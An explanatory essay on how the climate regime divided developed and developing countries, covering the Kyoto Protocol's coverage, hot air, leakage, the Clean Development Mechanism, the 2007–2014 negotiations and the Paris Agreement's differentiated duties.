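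Without the United States, the protocol could enter into force only if countries responsible for 55 per cent of Annex I's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. Russia's ratification met that threshold, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005. By then its targets covered a much smaller share of emissions than its drafters had planned. The table uses figures for carbon dioxide from burning fuel in *Towards COP17*, a briefing by Japan's foreign ministry for the 2011 climate conference. The 2009 row that includes the United States adds back that country's 18 per cent.

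| Countries counted | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|
| All countries with Kyoto targets, 1997 | 59% |
| The same without the United States, 1997 | 35% |
| Countries with targets plus the United States, 2009 | 44% |
| Countries with targets, without the United States, 2009 | 26% |

Even with full American participation, the share of emissions covered by targets would have fallen by 15 percentage points in twelve years, mostly because emissions grew fast in China and other exempt countries. The United States' absence lowered it by another 18 points. By 2009 countries outside the original list of targets emitted 56 per cent of the total. In 1997 the senators had expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of rich countries "as early as 2015", so if anything they underestimated the growth.

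Coverage fell again after 2012. In *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure*, a briefing for a Swedish environmental group, Trio (2024) puts coverage at 38 per cent of 1997 emissions in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, and 11 per cent of 2012 emissions in the second, from 2013 to 2020. (The European Commission gives about 18 per cent for the protocol as a whole, without naming a year.) This time, coverage fell mainly because countries left. Japan, Russia and Canada refused new targets, as the Associated Press (2011) reported, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later dropped out. The European Union accounted for more than 85 per cent of the emissions still under targets. The amendment containing those targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

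Japan justified its refusal by pointing to the countries without limits. In *Japan's position regarding the Kyoto Protocol* (2010), its foreign ministry called the arrangement "neither fair nor effective", since the United States and China together produced 40 per cent of energy-related carbon dioxide and neither had a target. The ministry also called it "groundless" to believe that the two would follow if other developed countries went first. It denied acting from narrow national interest, though Japan had to buy units abroad to meet its first target. Low coverage had become an argument for leaving, and each departure strengthened that argument for the countries that stayed.

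### Did the targets reduce emissions?

By 2012, emissions in the countries with binding targets were 22.6 per cent below their 1990 level, compared with a promised cut of 5 per cent, according to the UNFCCC. The Kyoto Protocol did not cause most of that fall, because industry in the former communist countries had collapsed before the protocol was negotiated. Their targets left them with large surpluses of allowances, which critics called "hot air".

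Shishlov and colleagues found that the 36 countries that took full part in the first period beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Hot air came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year and lenient rules for counting forests and land use added 0.4 billion, which together more than account for that margin. Nine of the 36 emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with units bought from others. All 36 legally complied, which shows how undemanding the combined target was.

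To find the protocol's own effect, researchers must estimate what its members would have emitted without it. *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (Maamoun, 2019) made this estimate using countries without targets and found that members emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have otherwise. *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2017) applied a related method to each major emitter separately and found very little evidence of any reduction. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of a few per cent is easy to miss in a single country. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, concluded in *AR6 WGIII Chapter 14* that Kyoto had led to measurable and substantial avoided emissions, which is closer to the first result.

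Results for the second period look better, but the countries that took second targets were largely those that already had strong climate policies and expected to succeed. Trio finds that the participants' emissions averaged about 26 per cent below the base year, against a target of 19 per cent. In 2020 they were 28 per cent below it, while those of industrialised countries that had stayed out were only 15 per cent below. Among the participants, Norway and Switzerland missed their targets at home and bought credits.

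### Emissions leakage

Limiting emissions in only some countries can raise them in others, which economists call leakage. Suppose a country with a target puts a price on carbon and cuts its emissions by 20 million tonnes. Of this, 18 million come from cleaner power stations, and 2 million come from steelworks that lose orders and produce a million tonnes less steel. Mills in an exempt country make that steel instead, but they burn more coal and emit 2.5 million tonnes, so world emissions from steel rise by half a million tonnes. The first country's lower demand for coal also reduces the world price, and buyers elsewhere burn enough extra to emit another 1.5 million tonnes. Leakage is 4 million tonnes out of 20, or 20 per cent, and total world emissions fall by 16 million tonnes.

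The country's own inventory still records a cut of 20 million tonnes, because the climate regime counts emissions where they occur. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr therefore compared emissions inside each country with its carbon footprint, the emissions caused by everything its people consume, including imports. Among 40 countries between 1995 and 2007, they estimated that taking on a Kyoto target reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent and left the footprint unchanged. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), they found that having a target increased the carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8 per cent.

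Taken at face value, these results mean that leakage cancelled the whole benefit. However, the data end before the first commitment period began, and China's export boom is hard to separate from the effect of the protocol because China joined the World Trade Organization in late 2001, shortly before most members ratified the protocol. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no sign that the European Union's carbon market, European governments' main policy for limiting industrial emissions, had shifted production abroad. But carbon prices were low for most of the period they studied, and governments gave factories most of their allowances free, partly to prevent leakage. Partial coverage did not clearly drive industry out of Europe, but it discouraged governments from setting a carbon price high enough to test whether it would.

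### Paying exempt countries to cut

The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was meant to cut emissions in countries without targets. A developer in a developing country could propose a project such as a wind farm and estimate what emissions would have been without it. Auditors checked the result, and a UN board issued one credit for each tonne avoided. A government or company in a country with a target could buy the credit and emit one tonne more.

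If a wind farm in India avoids 100,000 tonnes of emissions and a German utility uses the credits to emit 100,000 tonnes, world emissions do not change, and the German target costs less to meet. But if the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, the credits represent no reduction, and world emissions are 100,000 tonnes higher than if the utility had cut its own. A project that would not have gone ahead without the credits is called "additional". Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and the buyer and the seller both gain if the project is judged additional.

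Most of the evidence suggests that many Clean Development Mechanism credits did not represent real emission reductions. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), Cames and colleagues reviewed the main project types and judged that 85 per cent of projects were unlikely to deliver real reductions of the size credited, while 2 per cent were very likely to. Wind and hydropower did poorly because credits added little to developers' income from selling electricity. Calel and colleagues studied 1,350 Indian wind farms in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2021) and estimated that at least 52 per cent of the credits approved for wind power in India went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway.

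Projects to destroy industrial gases had the opposite problem. Factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, and the protocol's rules counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that produced 100 tonnes of refrigerant and 3 tonnes of waste gas could earn about 35,000 credits for burning the waste. At $10 a credit, that was worth more than the refrigerant. The credits funded destruction that few owners would have paid for otherwise, but their price also gave owners a reason to make more refrigerant. The parties were worried enough to adopt a separate UNFCCC decision on new plants in 2005.

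Jamwal and Rosencranz, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, argue that the CDM let developed countries buy a "right to pollute" when CBDR required them to lead. This objection would hold even if every credit were sound. The CDM did limited practical damage, because it supplied only about 0.3 billion tonnes of credits a year, and Shishlov and colleagues found that the members would have met their combined target without them.

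The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) drew exempt countries in to the extent that their governments set up offices to approve projects and their companies learned to measure emissions. China received more than half of the credits. But the CDM also made exemption more valuable. A Chinese factory could sell its reductions abroad because China had no target of its own to meet with them. A government that accepted a limit would have had to give up some of that income or count the reductions twice.

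### Would equal duties have kept developing countries out?

Exempting developing countries almost certainly widened participation, at least in the 1990s. Developing countries refused even modest commitments at Berlin, and most of them opposed Argentina's and Kazakhstan's offers to take on targets voluntarily. The nearest thing to a test is Turkey, which stayed out of the convention for more than a decade over its place on the convention's lists of countries. Pauw and colleagues conclude that differentiation was essential to reaching any agreement in the 1990s, though they think it later became a major obstacle.

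A climate agreement can also give each country a different binding limit, rather than exempting some countries or imposing equal duties on all. The European Union divided its joint Kyoto target among its members in this way, partly according to wealth. The European Commission lists cuts of 28 per cent for Luxembourg and 21 per cent for Germany, while Greece and Portugal, which were poorer, had room to grow and could increase their emissions by 25 and 27 per cent. Similar limits for China or Brazil would have reflected differences in capability and might have met the Senate's first condition.

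Developing countries might have accepted emissions limits if the limits had been generous. Russia and Ukraine took Kyoto Protocol targets far above their likely emissions and gained allowances to sell. But generous limits for developing countries would have created more surplus allowances that represented no real cuts, and even a loose limit would have set the precedent that these countries feared. They probably would not have joined without the exemption, but their membership led to few reductions while the exemption applied.

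### Did the exemption cost the regime the United States?

The exemption made US ratification impossible on the terms agreed at Kyoto, since both Clinton and the Senate had made developing-country participation a condition. Removing it would not have made ratification likely. A treaty with limits for China would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate vote, and the Senate had also objected to the cost. After 2001, the president also opposed limits on carbon dioxide at home. The United States has since withdrawn twice from the Paris Agreement, which exempts neither China nor India.

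Other countries' choices also suggest that the exemption mattered less than domestic politics. The European Union and Japan ratified the protocol with the exemption in it. Australia at first refused, then ratified in 2007 after a change of government, although developing countries still had no targets. Canada ratified in 2002 and withdrew in 2011 under a different government.

American membership might also have reduced emissions less than the country's absence suggests. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that if the United States and Canada had taken part with the emissions they actually had, the group's annual surplus would have shrunk from 2.4 billion tonnes to 1.4 billion. The two countries could have complied by buying Russian and Ukrainian hot air, without further cuts at home. Their participation would have mattered more for what came after 2012, because Japan could then have complained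 only about China's lack of a target and not about the world's largest economy lacking one too.

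## Why did the division stall the negotiations between 2007 and 2014?

The first Kyoto targets ran out in 2012, and from 2007 governments argued about what should follow them. Developed countries would not accept another round of limits unless China and the other large emitters accepted them too. Large developing countries were legally exempt and would not give up the exemption until developed countries had cut their own emissions and delivered the money and technology they had promised.

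A developed country that accepted new limits alone risked higher costs for its industry, and the United States also risked the Senate rejecting the treaty. China and India feared limits on their growth and also stood to lose bargaining power. Under Article 4(7) of the climate convention, how much developing countries do depends on how far developed countries meet their duties on finance and technology. *Understanding the Lima Climate Conference* (2015), a paper from South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, treats this link as basic to CBDR. A developing country that accepted unconditional limits would have weakened its best argument for payment. In December 2014, Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, was still calling on developed countries to "honor their commitments" on money and technology (Beijing Review, 2014).

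### Two tracks after Bali

After the Bali conference of December 2007, the parties negotiated in two groups. One worked on further Kyoto targets for Annex I countries. The other worked under the convention and so included the United States, which had stayed out of Kyoto. The arrangement suited developing countries because the Kyoto group could discuss only developed countries' obligations. But developed countries were reluctant to settle their Kyoto targets before they knew what the United States and China would do in the other group.

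The Bali Action Plan, the agenda for the second group, also treated developed and developing countries separately. UNFCCC's *The Bali Action Plan at a glance* lists developed countries' "commitments" and developing countries' "actions" under separate headings. Developed countries had to make comparable efforts, so the United States could not do much less than Kyoto's members. Developing countries were to receive outside technology and finance for their actions. Even so, they had now agreed to negotiate over their own emissions, which the Berlin Mandate had ruled out. The plan also used "developed" and "developing" instead of the annexes and defined neither term, which left room to argue over which countries belonged in each category.

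In 2009 the European Union proposed moving the operative provisions of the Kyoto Protocol into a single new agreement. Developing countries refused and accused the Union of trying to demolish both the protocol and CBDR, according to Pauw and colleagues. The Union saw a single treaty as the way to bind the United States and China alongside itself, but developing countries would have had to give up the only treaty that set binding targets for rich countries and none for them.

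### Pledges in two forms

At Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on the treaty they had planned, and a group of leaders wrote a short political accord instead. Both developed and developing countries put forward figures for 2020 under the accord. Negotiators called the division between the two groups the "firewall", and American diplomats writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2017) credit the accord with removing its "first bricks".

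| Party | Pledged cut by 2020 | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% | Emissions in 1990 |
| United States | 17% | Emissions in 2005 |
| Brazil | 36.1–38.9% | Emissions expected in 2020 without new policies |
| South Africa | 34% | Emissions expected in 2020 without new policies |
| China | 40–45% | Emissions per unit of output in 2005 |
| India | 20–25% | Emissions per unit of output in 2005 |

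The largest percentages in the table do not represent the largest cuts in emissions. An economy that grows by 7 per cent a year for fifteen years becomes about 2.8 times as large, so its emissions can double even if it cuts emissions per unit of output by a quarter. The four developing countries could therefore make pledges and keep growing. They also guarded against setting a precedent. South Africa made its figure conditional on a global deal and foreign support. Pauw and colleagues note that Brazil declared that nobody should treat its pledge as a yardstick for other emerging economies.

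A year later, at Cancún, the parties brought these pledges into the UN process. All the major economies had now pledged explicit action under the convention for the first time, according to *COP 16 Cancun*, a summary by the American think tank C2ES. Rajamani (2015), in *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*, calls the result self-differentiation, meaning that each state sets its own level of duty, but within a structure that still had two parts. Developed countries put forward economy-wide emission targets, while developing countries could choose both the form and the level of their actions.

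The Cancún preamble went further than the convention in explaining why rich countries should act. It said that developed countries "must take the lead" because of "this historical responsibility", a link that developing countries had wanted for two decades. But the link was in a preamble, and the parties attached no figure to it.

### The omission at Durban

At Durban in December 2011, the parties opened talks on an agreement that they would adopt in 2015 and apply from 2020. The agreement would be "applicable to all Parties", and the mandate, unlike earlier ones, did not mention CBDR. C2ES (2011) concluded that this effectively discarded Kyoto's sharp differentiation. The United States, other developed countries and some developing ones read the phrase in much the same way, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Confronting the Elephant in the Room*. India replied that "applicable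 to all" left the annexes unchanged. India had a legal point, since a treaty can apply to every party and still give them different duties, as the convention does.

The European Union was willing to take new Kyoto targets after 2012, almost alone, if everyone else agreed to a mandate to negotiate a legally binding successor. The draft going into the closing session allowed for a protocol, another legal instrument or a "legal outcome". India had asked for the last option because it was the loosest, and Connie Hedegaard, the EU climate commissioner, wanted to delete it. Jayanti Natarajan, India's environment minister, asked how she could "give a blank cheque" when she did not know what the new agreement would contain. She said India had 1.2 billion people and emitted 1.7 tonnes per person.

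At about 3:30 on Sunday morning, the conference president sent the two sides to talk on the floor of the hall. According to a witness cited in Raman's *Major clash of paradigms in launch of new climate talks*, India offered to drop "legal outcome" if the text included equity and CBDR. The witness said the European Union was ready to agree, but Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, said those words "will never fly". Delegates settled on "agreed outcome with legal force" instead. Raman credits a Brazilian diplomat with that wording. According to Darby's *Susan Biniaz talks to RTCC about six words*, Stern credited Biniaz, the State Department lawyer who had negotiated the convention's article on CBDR.

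Raman was writing for the Third World Network, a campaign group close to the developing countries' position, and the witness is anonymous. If the account is right, Europe and India could have agreed that night on a text that included CBDR, but the United States stopped them. Including CBDR would not have set a target for any country. But American negotiators had seen the Berlin Mandate settle the basic terms of the Kyoto Protocol two years before it was written, and the Senate had rejected those terms. Stern's refusal is easier to understand as an attempt to prevent another such mandate.

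Developing countries also argued that, because the new agreement was to be "under the Convention", the convention's principles, including CBDR, governed it.

### From commitments to contributions

Over the next two years the parties avoided the disputed term CBDR, referring at Doha in 2012 and Warsaw in 2013 only to the convention's "principles", without naming any. The UNFCCC's Warsaw decision describes the negotiations as "guided by the principles of the Convention". Developing countries could read this as a reference to CBDR, while the United States could say that it had conceded nothing new. The dispute had not softened. Raman describes a deep divide between developed and developing countries at the final session in Warsaw, which closed almost two days late.

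Warsaw also changed the term for what countries would put forward. Since Bali, "commitments" had meant what developed countries owed, and China and India would not accept the word for themselves. The parties instead invited every country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution", without deciding its legal status. This gave developed countries a single term for everyone and let developing countries avoid one that implied a binding limit. Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* (2014) dates the real shift in the negotiations to this change of term.

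The parties left open what a contribution had to contain. Developed countries wanted it to cover only emission cuts, while developing countries wanted it to cover adaptation too, and wanted rich countries to include the finance and technology they would supply. They also disagreed about what to do first. One group of developing countries argued in 2014 that the parties should settle the content of the new agreement, including who owed what, before preparing contributions, but developed countries wanted to start with the contributions. The order mattered because once every country had submitted the same kind of emissions plan, it would have been hard to write different duties for developed and developing countries into the agreement.

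### Divisions among developing countries

The G77 and China did not want one thing. On the last night at Durban, Grenada spoke for the Alliance of Small Island States against India's "legal outcome", which it feared would let large emitters carry on as before. It summed up the position of the islands as "if they develop we die". Gambia, speaking for the least developed countries, also wanted a binding instrument, and so did Bangladesh. China, Pakistan, Bolivia, Egypt and the Philippines were among those who backed India. (Pauw and colleagues write that India ended up alone, which is hard to square with Raman's record of the speeches.)

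The islands still thought rich countries should do the most. At Copenhagen they had asked developed countries to cut emissions to at least 45 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, but they had also asked developing countries for significant cuts below their expected emissions. For a low-lying state, a tonne of carbon dioxide from China does the same harm as a tonne from Germany. The exemption was of little benefit to the islands, because they emitted little, and it also covered large emitters whose growing emissions threatened them.

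Brazil, South Africa, India and China coordinated as the BASIC group but took different positions. South Africa favoured a new legally binding agreement at Durban, according to Pauw and colleagues. By 2013 it was calling for binding duties for all countries, with absolute emissions cuts for developed countries and cuts below expected emissions for developing ones. Some African campaign groups had already accused it of breaking ranks when it announced its own target. Brazil also accepted a binding agreement, but in 2013 it still wanted a legal separation between Annex I and other countries. By the Lima conference of December 2014 it was proposing "concentric circles", with different expectations for developed countries, emerging economies and the least developed countries. India and China continued to support the 1992 division of countries into two groups.

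India and China also belonged to the Like-Minded Developing Countries, the group that defended the old division most firmly and had argued over the order of work. South Centre lists 24 members, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Venezuela, Malaysia and Mali. Brazil and South Africa were not members. Qatar and Mali had almost nothing in common economically, but both richer and poorer members had reason to keep the division. A new category such as "major economies" or "countries in a position to do so" could have ended the richer members' exemption, and the poorer members feared losing the link between their own actions and foreign support.

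These splits weakened the bloc on the agreement's legal form, where the islands and the poorest countries could side with Europe. They mattered less on money, which nearly every developing country wanted. At Lima, the African Group and the least developed countries joined the Like-Minded countries in rejecting a draft they thought favoured rich countries.

### The American and Chinese formula

On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' next climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China would stop its emissions from growing by around 2030, the first time it had set a date for a peak. They also committed to a 2015 agreement that reflected CBDR and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances".

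Biniaz wrote the last phrase. She told Darby that the two governments had discussed several versions and that she had "many different options" ready. The United States could accept CBDR with this addition because it objected mostly to the lists. The Hindu reported that Stern said at Lima that he favoured the principle but that the 1992 categories had become untenable. On the American reading, a country's duties would change as its circumstances changed.

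China gave up little on paper. The Americans had accepted in writing the term they had kept out of the Durban mandate, and the added phrase neither moved China to another list nor set a point at which it would have to move. Rajamani notes that the phrase can also be read as adding almost nothing, because "respective capabilities" already depend on national circumstances. China chose its own target for peak emissions, and it had domestic reasons to set one, including severe air pollution and worries about energy security.

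### How the phrase entered the Lima decision

The Lima conference opened less than three weeks later and nearly collapsed. The two officials chairing the negotiations, one from Germany and one from Trinidad and Tobago, produced drafts that many developing countries considered biased. An early version made emission cuts a compulsory part of each contribution and left finance optional. Countries with "sufficient capability" would be expected to set absolute targets, whichever list they were on, and the draft tied CBDR to "evolving" national circumstances. The final draft did not mention CBDR. On the night the conference was due to end, most developing countries rejected it, and Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, the Peruvian minister presiding over the conference, took over.

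The Like-Minded countries told Pulgar-Vidal that restoring CBDR was their first demand, according to the Third World Network (2014). King's *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal* reports that Stern and Xie Zhenhua met on the Saturday afternoon and offered the wording from their joint announcement. China, the largest member of the Like-Minded group, had therefore already approved the text, as had the United States, the government most opposed to CBDR in its old form. Pulgar-Vidal included the wording unchanged in his new draft, which the parties adopted early on Sunday 14 December, more than thirty hours late.

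Malaysia, speaking for the Like-Minded countries, declared that the principle "has been restored". Michael Jacobs, a former British government adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from the same paragraph, writing that the firewall "has been breached" (Jacobs 2014). Some African delegates also saw a loss, because the phrase might allow some developing countries to be treated differently from the rest. The word "evolving" would have supported Jacobs, since it implies that duties change over time, but "different" does not settle whether they do.

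The rest of the decision supports Jacobs's reading, because it asked every country for a contribution without using the annexes to decide what kind. Developing countries did win limits on that request, as contributions could include adaptation and there would be no official assessment of each one before the Paris conference. They obtained only a weak appeal to developed countries to provide more finance.

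Stern did not think the phrase had settled the matter. The negotiators left Lima with 39 pages of options for the text of the Paris agreement and a year to choose among them.

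## How did the Paris Agreement change the division?

The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, has no lists of countries. Its articles still give different duties to "developed country Parties" and "developing country Parties", but UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* defines neither term. Article 1 uses the definitions in the 1992 convention, which does not define the terms either. No official body has the power to classify a country, so each government classifies itself through the kind of climate plan it submits and the support it offers or asks for.

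Negotiators left the terms open because they could not agree on them. Rajamani, who worked on the secretariat's drafting team at the conference, reports in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* that Turkey and the former communist countries tried to make sure they would count as developing countries, and so qualify for any benefits. The argument went on until the end. Under the final agreement, a country can choose its own duties more easily than it can qualify for money. When Turkey ratified in 2021, after its long campaign to leave the convention's lists, it declared that it would carry out the agreement as a developing country. But it remained ineligible for the Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund, because it is still in Annex I of the convention.

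| | Convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Annexes I and II, by name | Annex I, with targets in Annex B | "Developed" and "developing", undefined |
| Emission limits | Annex I aims to return to 1990 levels | Binding targets for Annex B only | Every party writes its own plan |
| Money for developing countries | Annex II must provide it | Annex II must provide it | Developed countries must, others may |
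| Reporting | Earlier and fuller for Annex I | Extra duties for Annex I only | One set of rules, with flexibility |
| Changing group | Amendment, with the country's consent | Amendment, with the country's consent | No procedure |

### Keeping the principle

Wherever CBDR appears in the agreement, it is followed by "in the light of different national circumstances", the phrase the United States and China had agreed on in 2014. Its most important appearance is in Article 2.2, under which the agreement "will be implemented to reflect" equity and CBDR. According to Rajamani, most developing countries wanted the stronger wording "shall be implemented on the basis of" the principle. The European Union and the Umbrella Group, an alliance of mostly developed countries that includes the United States, Japan and Russia, wanted a statement that the agreement "reflects" the principle.

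Developing countries were wary of the word "reflects". If the agreement already reflected CBDR, the duties it contained would define CBDR, and nobody could later argue that the principle required more of rich countries. The compromise wording avoids equating the principle with those duties, but does not make the principle a binding instruction.

The parties also disagreed about how far the convention, and so its lists, should govern the new treaty. Developing countries wanted the agreement to enhance "the implementation of the Convention", while most developed countries wanted it to enhance only the convention's objective of stabilising greenhouse gases. China and the Umbrella Group settled on "the implementation of the Convention, including its objective". Rajamani thinks a lawyer could read this either as bringing the whole convention into the agreement or as simply stating that the agreement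 helps carry out the convention. Until the last days of the negotiations, China also wanted the title to include the words "under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change".

### Who must cut emissions

The verbs in each article determine how binding it is. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, explains that "shall" normally creates a legal duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, while "will" usually expresses what the parties expect. "Each Party shall" binds every state separately, but "Parties shall" may bind them only as a group.

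Article 4.2 requires each party to prepare, submit and maintain successive nationally determined contributions (NDCs) "that it intends to achieve", and to pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them. These duties apply to developed and developing countries alike, as do the duties to submit a new NDC every five years and to explain it clearly. The rules don't fix what an NDC contains or require a party to achieve it. The European Union and the small island states wanted a duty to implement or achieve NDCs, but the United States, China and India opposed it, so the main division on this question was not between developed and developing countries.

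Article 4.3 adds that each new NDC "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", in keeping with CBDR. Lawyers disagree about whether this is binding. Rajamani calls it a firm expectation short of a duty, while Voigt and Ferreira (2016), in *‘Dynamic Differentiation’*, include the article among the agreement's binding obligations. Either way, each government judges its own progress. It could tighten its existing target or move to a more demanding kind, for example from a limit on emissions per unit of output to a limit on total emissions.

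Only Article 4.4 separates the two groups on emissions. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with absolute, economy-wide targets, which cut total emissions from a fixed past level. Developing countries should keep increasing their efforts, and the article encourages them to move towards economy-wide targets "over time". Under Article 4.6, the least developed countries and small island states may submit strategies that reflect their special circumstances. *The Paris Climate Change Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) notes that the idea of moving gradually towards absolute targets came from Brazil's "concentric circles" proposal.

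### The last-minute change of a verb

On the final Saturday of the conference, the French presidency gave countries a text to accept or reject. In Article 4.4, developed countries "shall" undertake absolute targets, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. Earlier drafts had used "should" for both. Bodansky (2015), in *Reflections on the Paris Conference*, calls the appearance of "shall" a bit of a mystery.

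The American delegation could not accept a duty to have an absolute emissions target. The Senate was unlikely to approve a climate treaty, so President Obama planned to join the Paris Agreement without its approval, as American presidents do with many international agreements, including binding ones. The American negotiators therefore tried to limit the agreement's duties to those a president could arguably accept alone: procedural duties, duties the Senate had already approved in the 1992 convention, and duties that matched existing American law. A duty to have an absolute target was none of these, because no American law set a national limit on emissions. The United States had already announced such a target and would have chosen its level even if the treaty required one, but its lawyers could not let the treaty do so.

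The dispute delayed the closing session by more than an hour. According to Rajamani, the Like-Minded Developing Countries threatened to reopen other compromises if the word was changed. After talks among delegates and senior officials, the secretariat announced that "shall" had been a technical error and that the text would read "should". Nobody objected, and the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, declared the agreement adopted.

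Apart from its effect on American participation, the change made little practical difference. In a comment on Opinio Juris' *Is the Paris Agreement Historic?* (2015), Bodansky argued that other countries would criticise a developed country that lacked an absolute target whichever verb the article used, and that only the legal basis of their criticism would differ. The change also left some doubts about American law. Replying to Bodansky, the constitutional lawyer Marty Lederman argued that presidents acting alone have rather narrow power to bind the country, even to a duty to report. Joining without the Senate also made it easier for a later president to leave.

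### Who must pay and share technology

The old division survives most clearly in the rules on money. Under Article 9.1, developed countries "shall" provide financial resources to developing countries for both mitigation and adaptation. Under Article 9.3, they "should" continue to take the lead in mobilising climate finance, a wider term that includes private investment. Article 9.2 encourages "other Parties" to provide support voluntarily.

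The United States could accept "shall" in Article 9.1 because the duty is "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention", which the Senate had approved in 1992. Bodansky concludes that the only new financial duties on developed countries are to report on what they give and plan to give. The parties put the amount in a separate decision rather than in the agreement. A decision is easier to change and does not bind them in the same way.

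Article 9.1's reference to existing obligations also complicates the claim that the lists are gone. Under the convention, only countries in Annex II had to pay. A former communist country in Annex I could therefore argue that it has no existing obligation to continue, and so owes nothing under Article 9.1, however rich it has become. South Korea and Saudi Arabia could argue the same. Rajamani expected that some developing countries might use the annexes to interpret the undefined terms, and Article 9.1 gives them their strongest basis for doing so.

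Developed countries had wanted more donors, and drafts before Paris referred to countries "in a position" to pay or "with capacity" to pay. Many developing countries objected that somebody would have to assess which countries had the capacity, and that those countries would come under pressure to pay. The agreement's term, "other Parties", was neutral enough for both sides. Because of the same disagreement, several articles state that "support shall be provided" to developing countries without naming a provider. These clauses promise help from the regime as a whole, so a government that receives none cannot identify a particular state that failed to provide it.

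The rules on technology are weaker still. Under Article 10.2, parties must strengthen cooperation on developing and transferring technology, but the duty is probably collective. No country has to hand over a particular design, licence or machine. All parties should cooperate on capacity-building, which means training and institutions, and developed countries should increase their support for it (Article 11.3). Any party that gives such help, rich or poor, must report on it regularly, and developing countries that receive it should report on their progress.

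### Who must report, and who may ask for leniency

The agreement comes closest to treating countries alike in its rules on reporting. Before Paris, Annex I countries and the rest went through separate systems of review. The Like-Minded countries argued until the end of the conference for two systems in the new treaty as well, but lost to the European Union and the Umbrella Group. Under Article 13.7, each party must regularly submit an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress on its NDC. Independent experts review both, and each party must discuss its progress with other governments.

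Some differences remain. Developed countries must report the support they provide, other donors should do so, and developing countries should report what they need and receive. Article 13.2 also gives flexibility to "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". To use it, a country must be a developing country and must lack capacity. The Paris conference did not decide who would judge whether a country met either condition.

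In December 2018, at Katowice in Poland, the parties adopted most of the detailed rules for the agreement, known as the rulebook. Under these rules, each developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility. It must identify the rule it cannot meet, briefly explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when it will improve. The expert reviewers may not question its decision or ask whether it could have managed without flexibility. The rulebook does not define "developing country", so Singapore could claim flexibility on the same terms as Senegal.

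However, flexibility covers only particular rules and does not exempt a country from reporting. A country must normally report seven greenhouse gases or groups of gases for each year from 1990. A developing country that claims flexibility on both points may generally report three gases (carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide) for the reference year of its NDC and each year from 2020. It must still produce an inventory every two years. Only the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

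This exemption is narrower than the one the annexes gave. A government that wants leniency has to publicly admit a weakness and propose a date for fixing it, which a country that sees itself as a rising power may be reluctant to do. But missing the date has no consequences, since the country can claim the same flexibility again.

### What India owed before and after

India shows how much the Paris Agreement changed for a large emerging economy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, India had no emission target and could sell emission credits. It had only the convention's general duties, such as compiling an inventory, and the protocol explicitly added no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. India submitted only two full national reports to the UN in the twenty years after it ratified the convention.

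Under the Paris Agreement, India must submit a national climate plan (NDC) every five years, explain it, and pursue domestic measures to achieve it. It must report on its emissions and progress every two years and answer questions from other governments. Other parties expect each plan to go beyond the last one. In its first plan, India offered to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 33 to 35 per cent from the 2005 level by 2030, a larger reduction than it had pledged for 2020. It also promised to promote "a healthy and sustainable way of living", which reviewers could not measure. India may still receive support and claim flexibility in its reports, and it is not required to provide funding.

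India probably breaks no rule if it misses its target after making a genuine effort, but it does break one if it fails to submit a plan or a report. The agreement's compliance committee can take up a failure to submit, but it cannot consider whether a plan is ambitious enough or impose penalties. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus another 30 per cent.

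Under the Paris Agreement, Japan has nearly the same duties as India, except that Japan must also provide finance and report on it, and is advised on what kind of target to set. This is a large change from 1997, when only Japan accepted a binding target. The two countries' duties became more alike partly because India had to follow new procedures, but also because Japan no longer had to meet a specific emissions target.

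### Was the old division abandoned?

Bodansky, an American law professor and former State Department official, wrote three days after the conference that the agreement "completely abandons the Annex I/non-Annex I bifurcation". He cited the duties that apply to all parties, the common reporting system and the wider group of possible donors. He also thought many developing countries had accepted this reluctantly and would try to regain what they had given up.

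Stephen Howes, an Australian economist, disputed this in *How undifferentiated is the Paris Agreement?* (2016). He counted 15 references to developed countries in the agreement and 56 to developing ones. He also proposed using Article 4.4 as a test of status. If a country does not submit an absolute target, the regime evidently does not treat it as developed. Mexico, South Korea and Singapore did not submit one in 2015, so Howes concluded that the regime still treated them as developing countries, based on their incomes some twenty years earlier.

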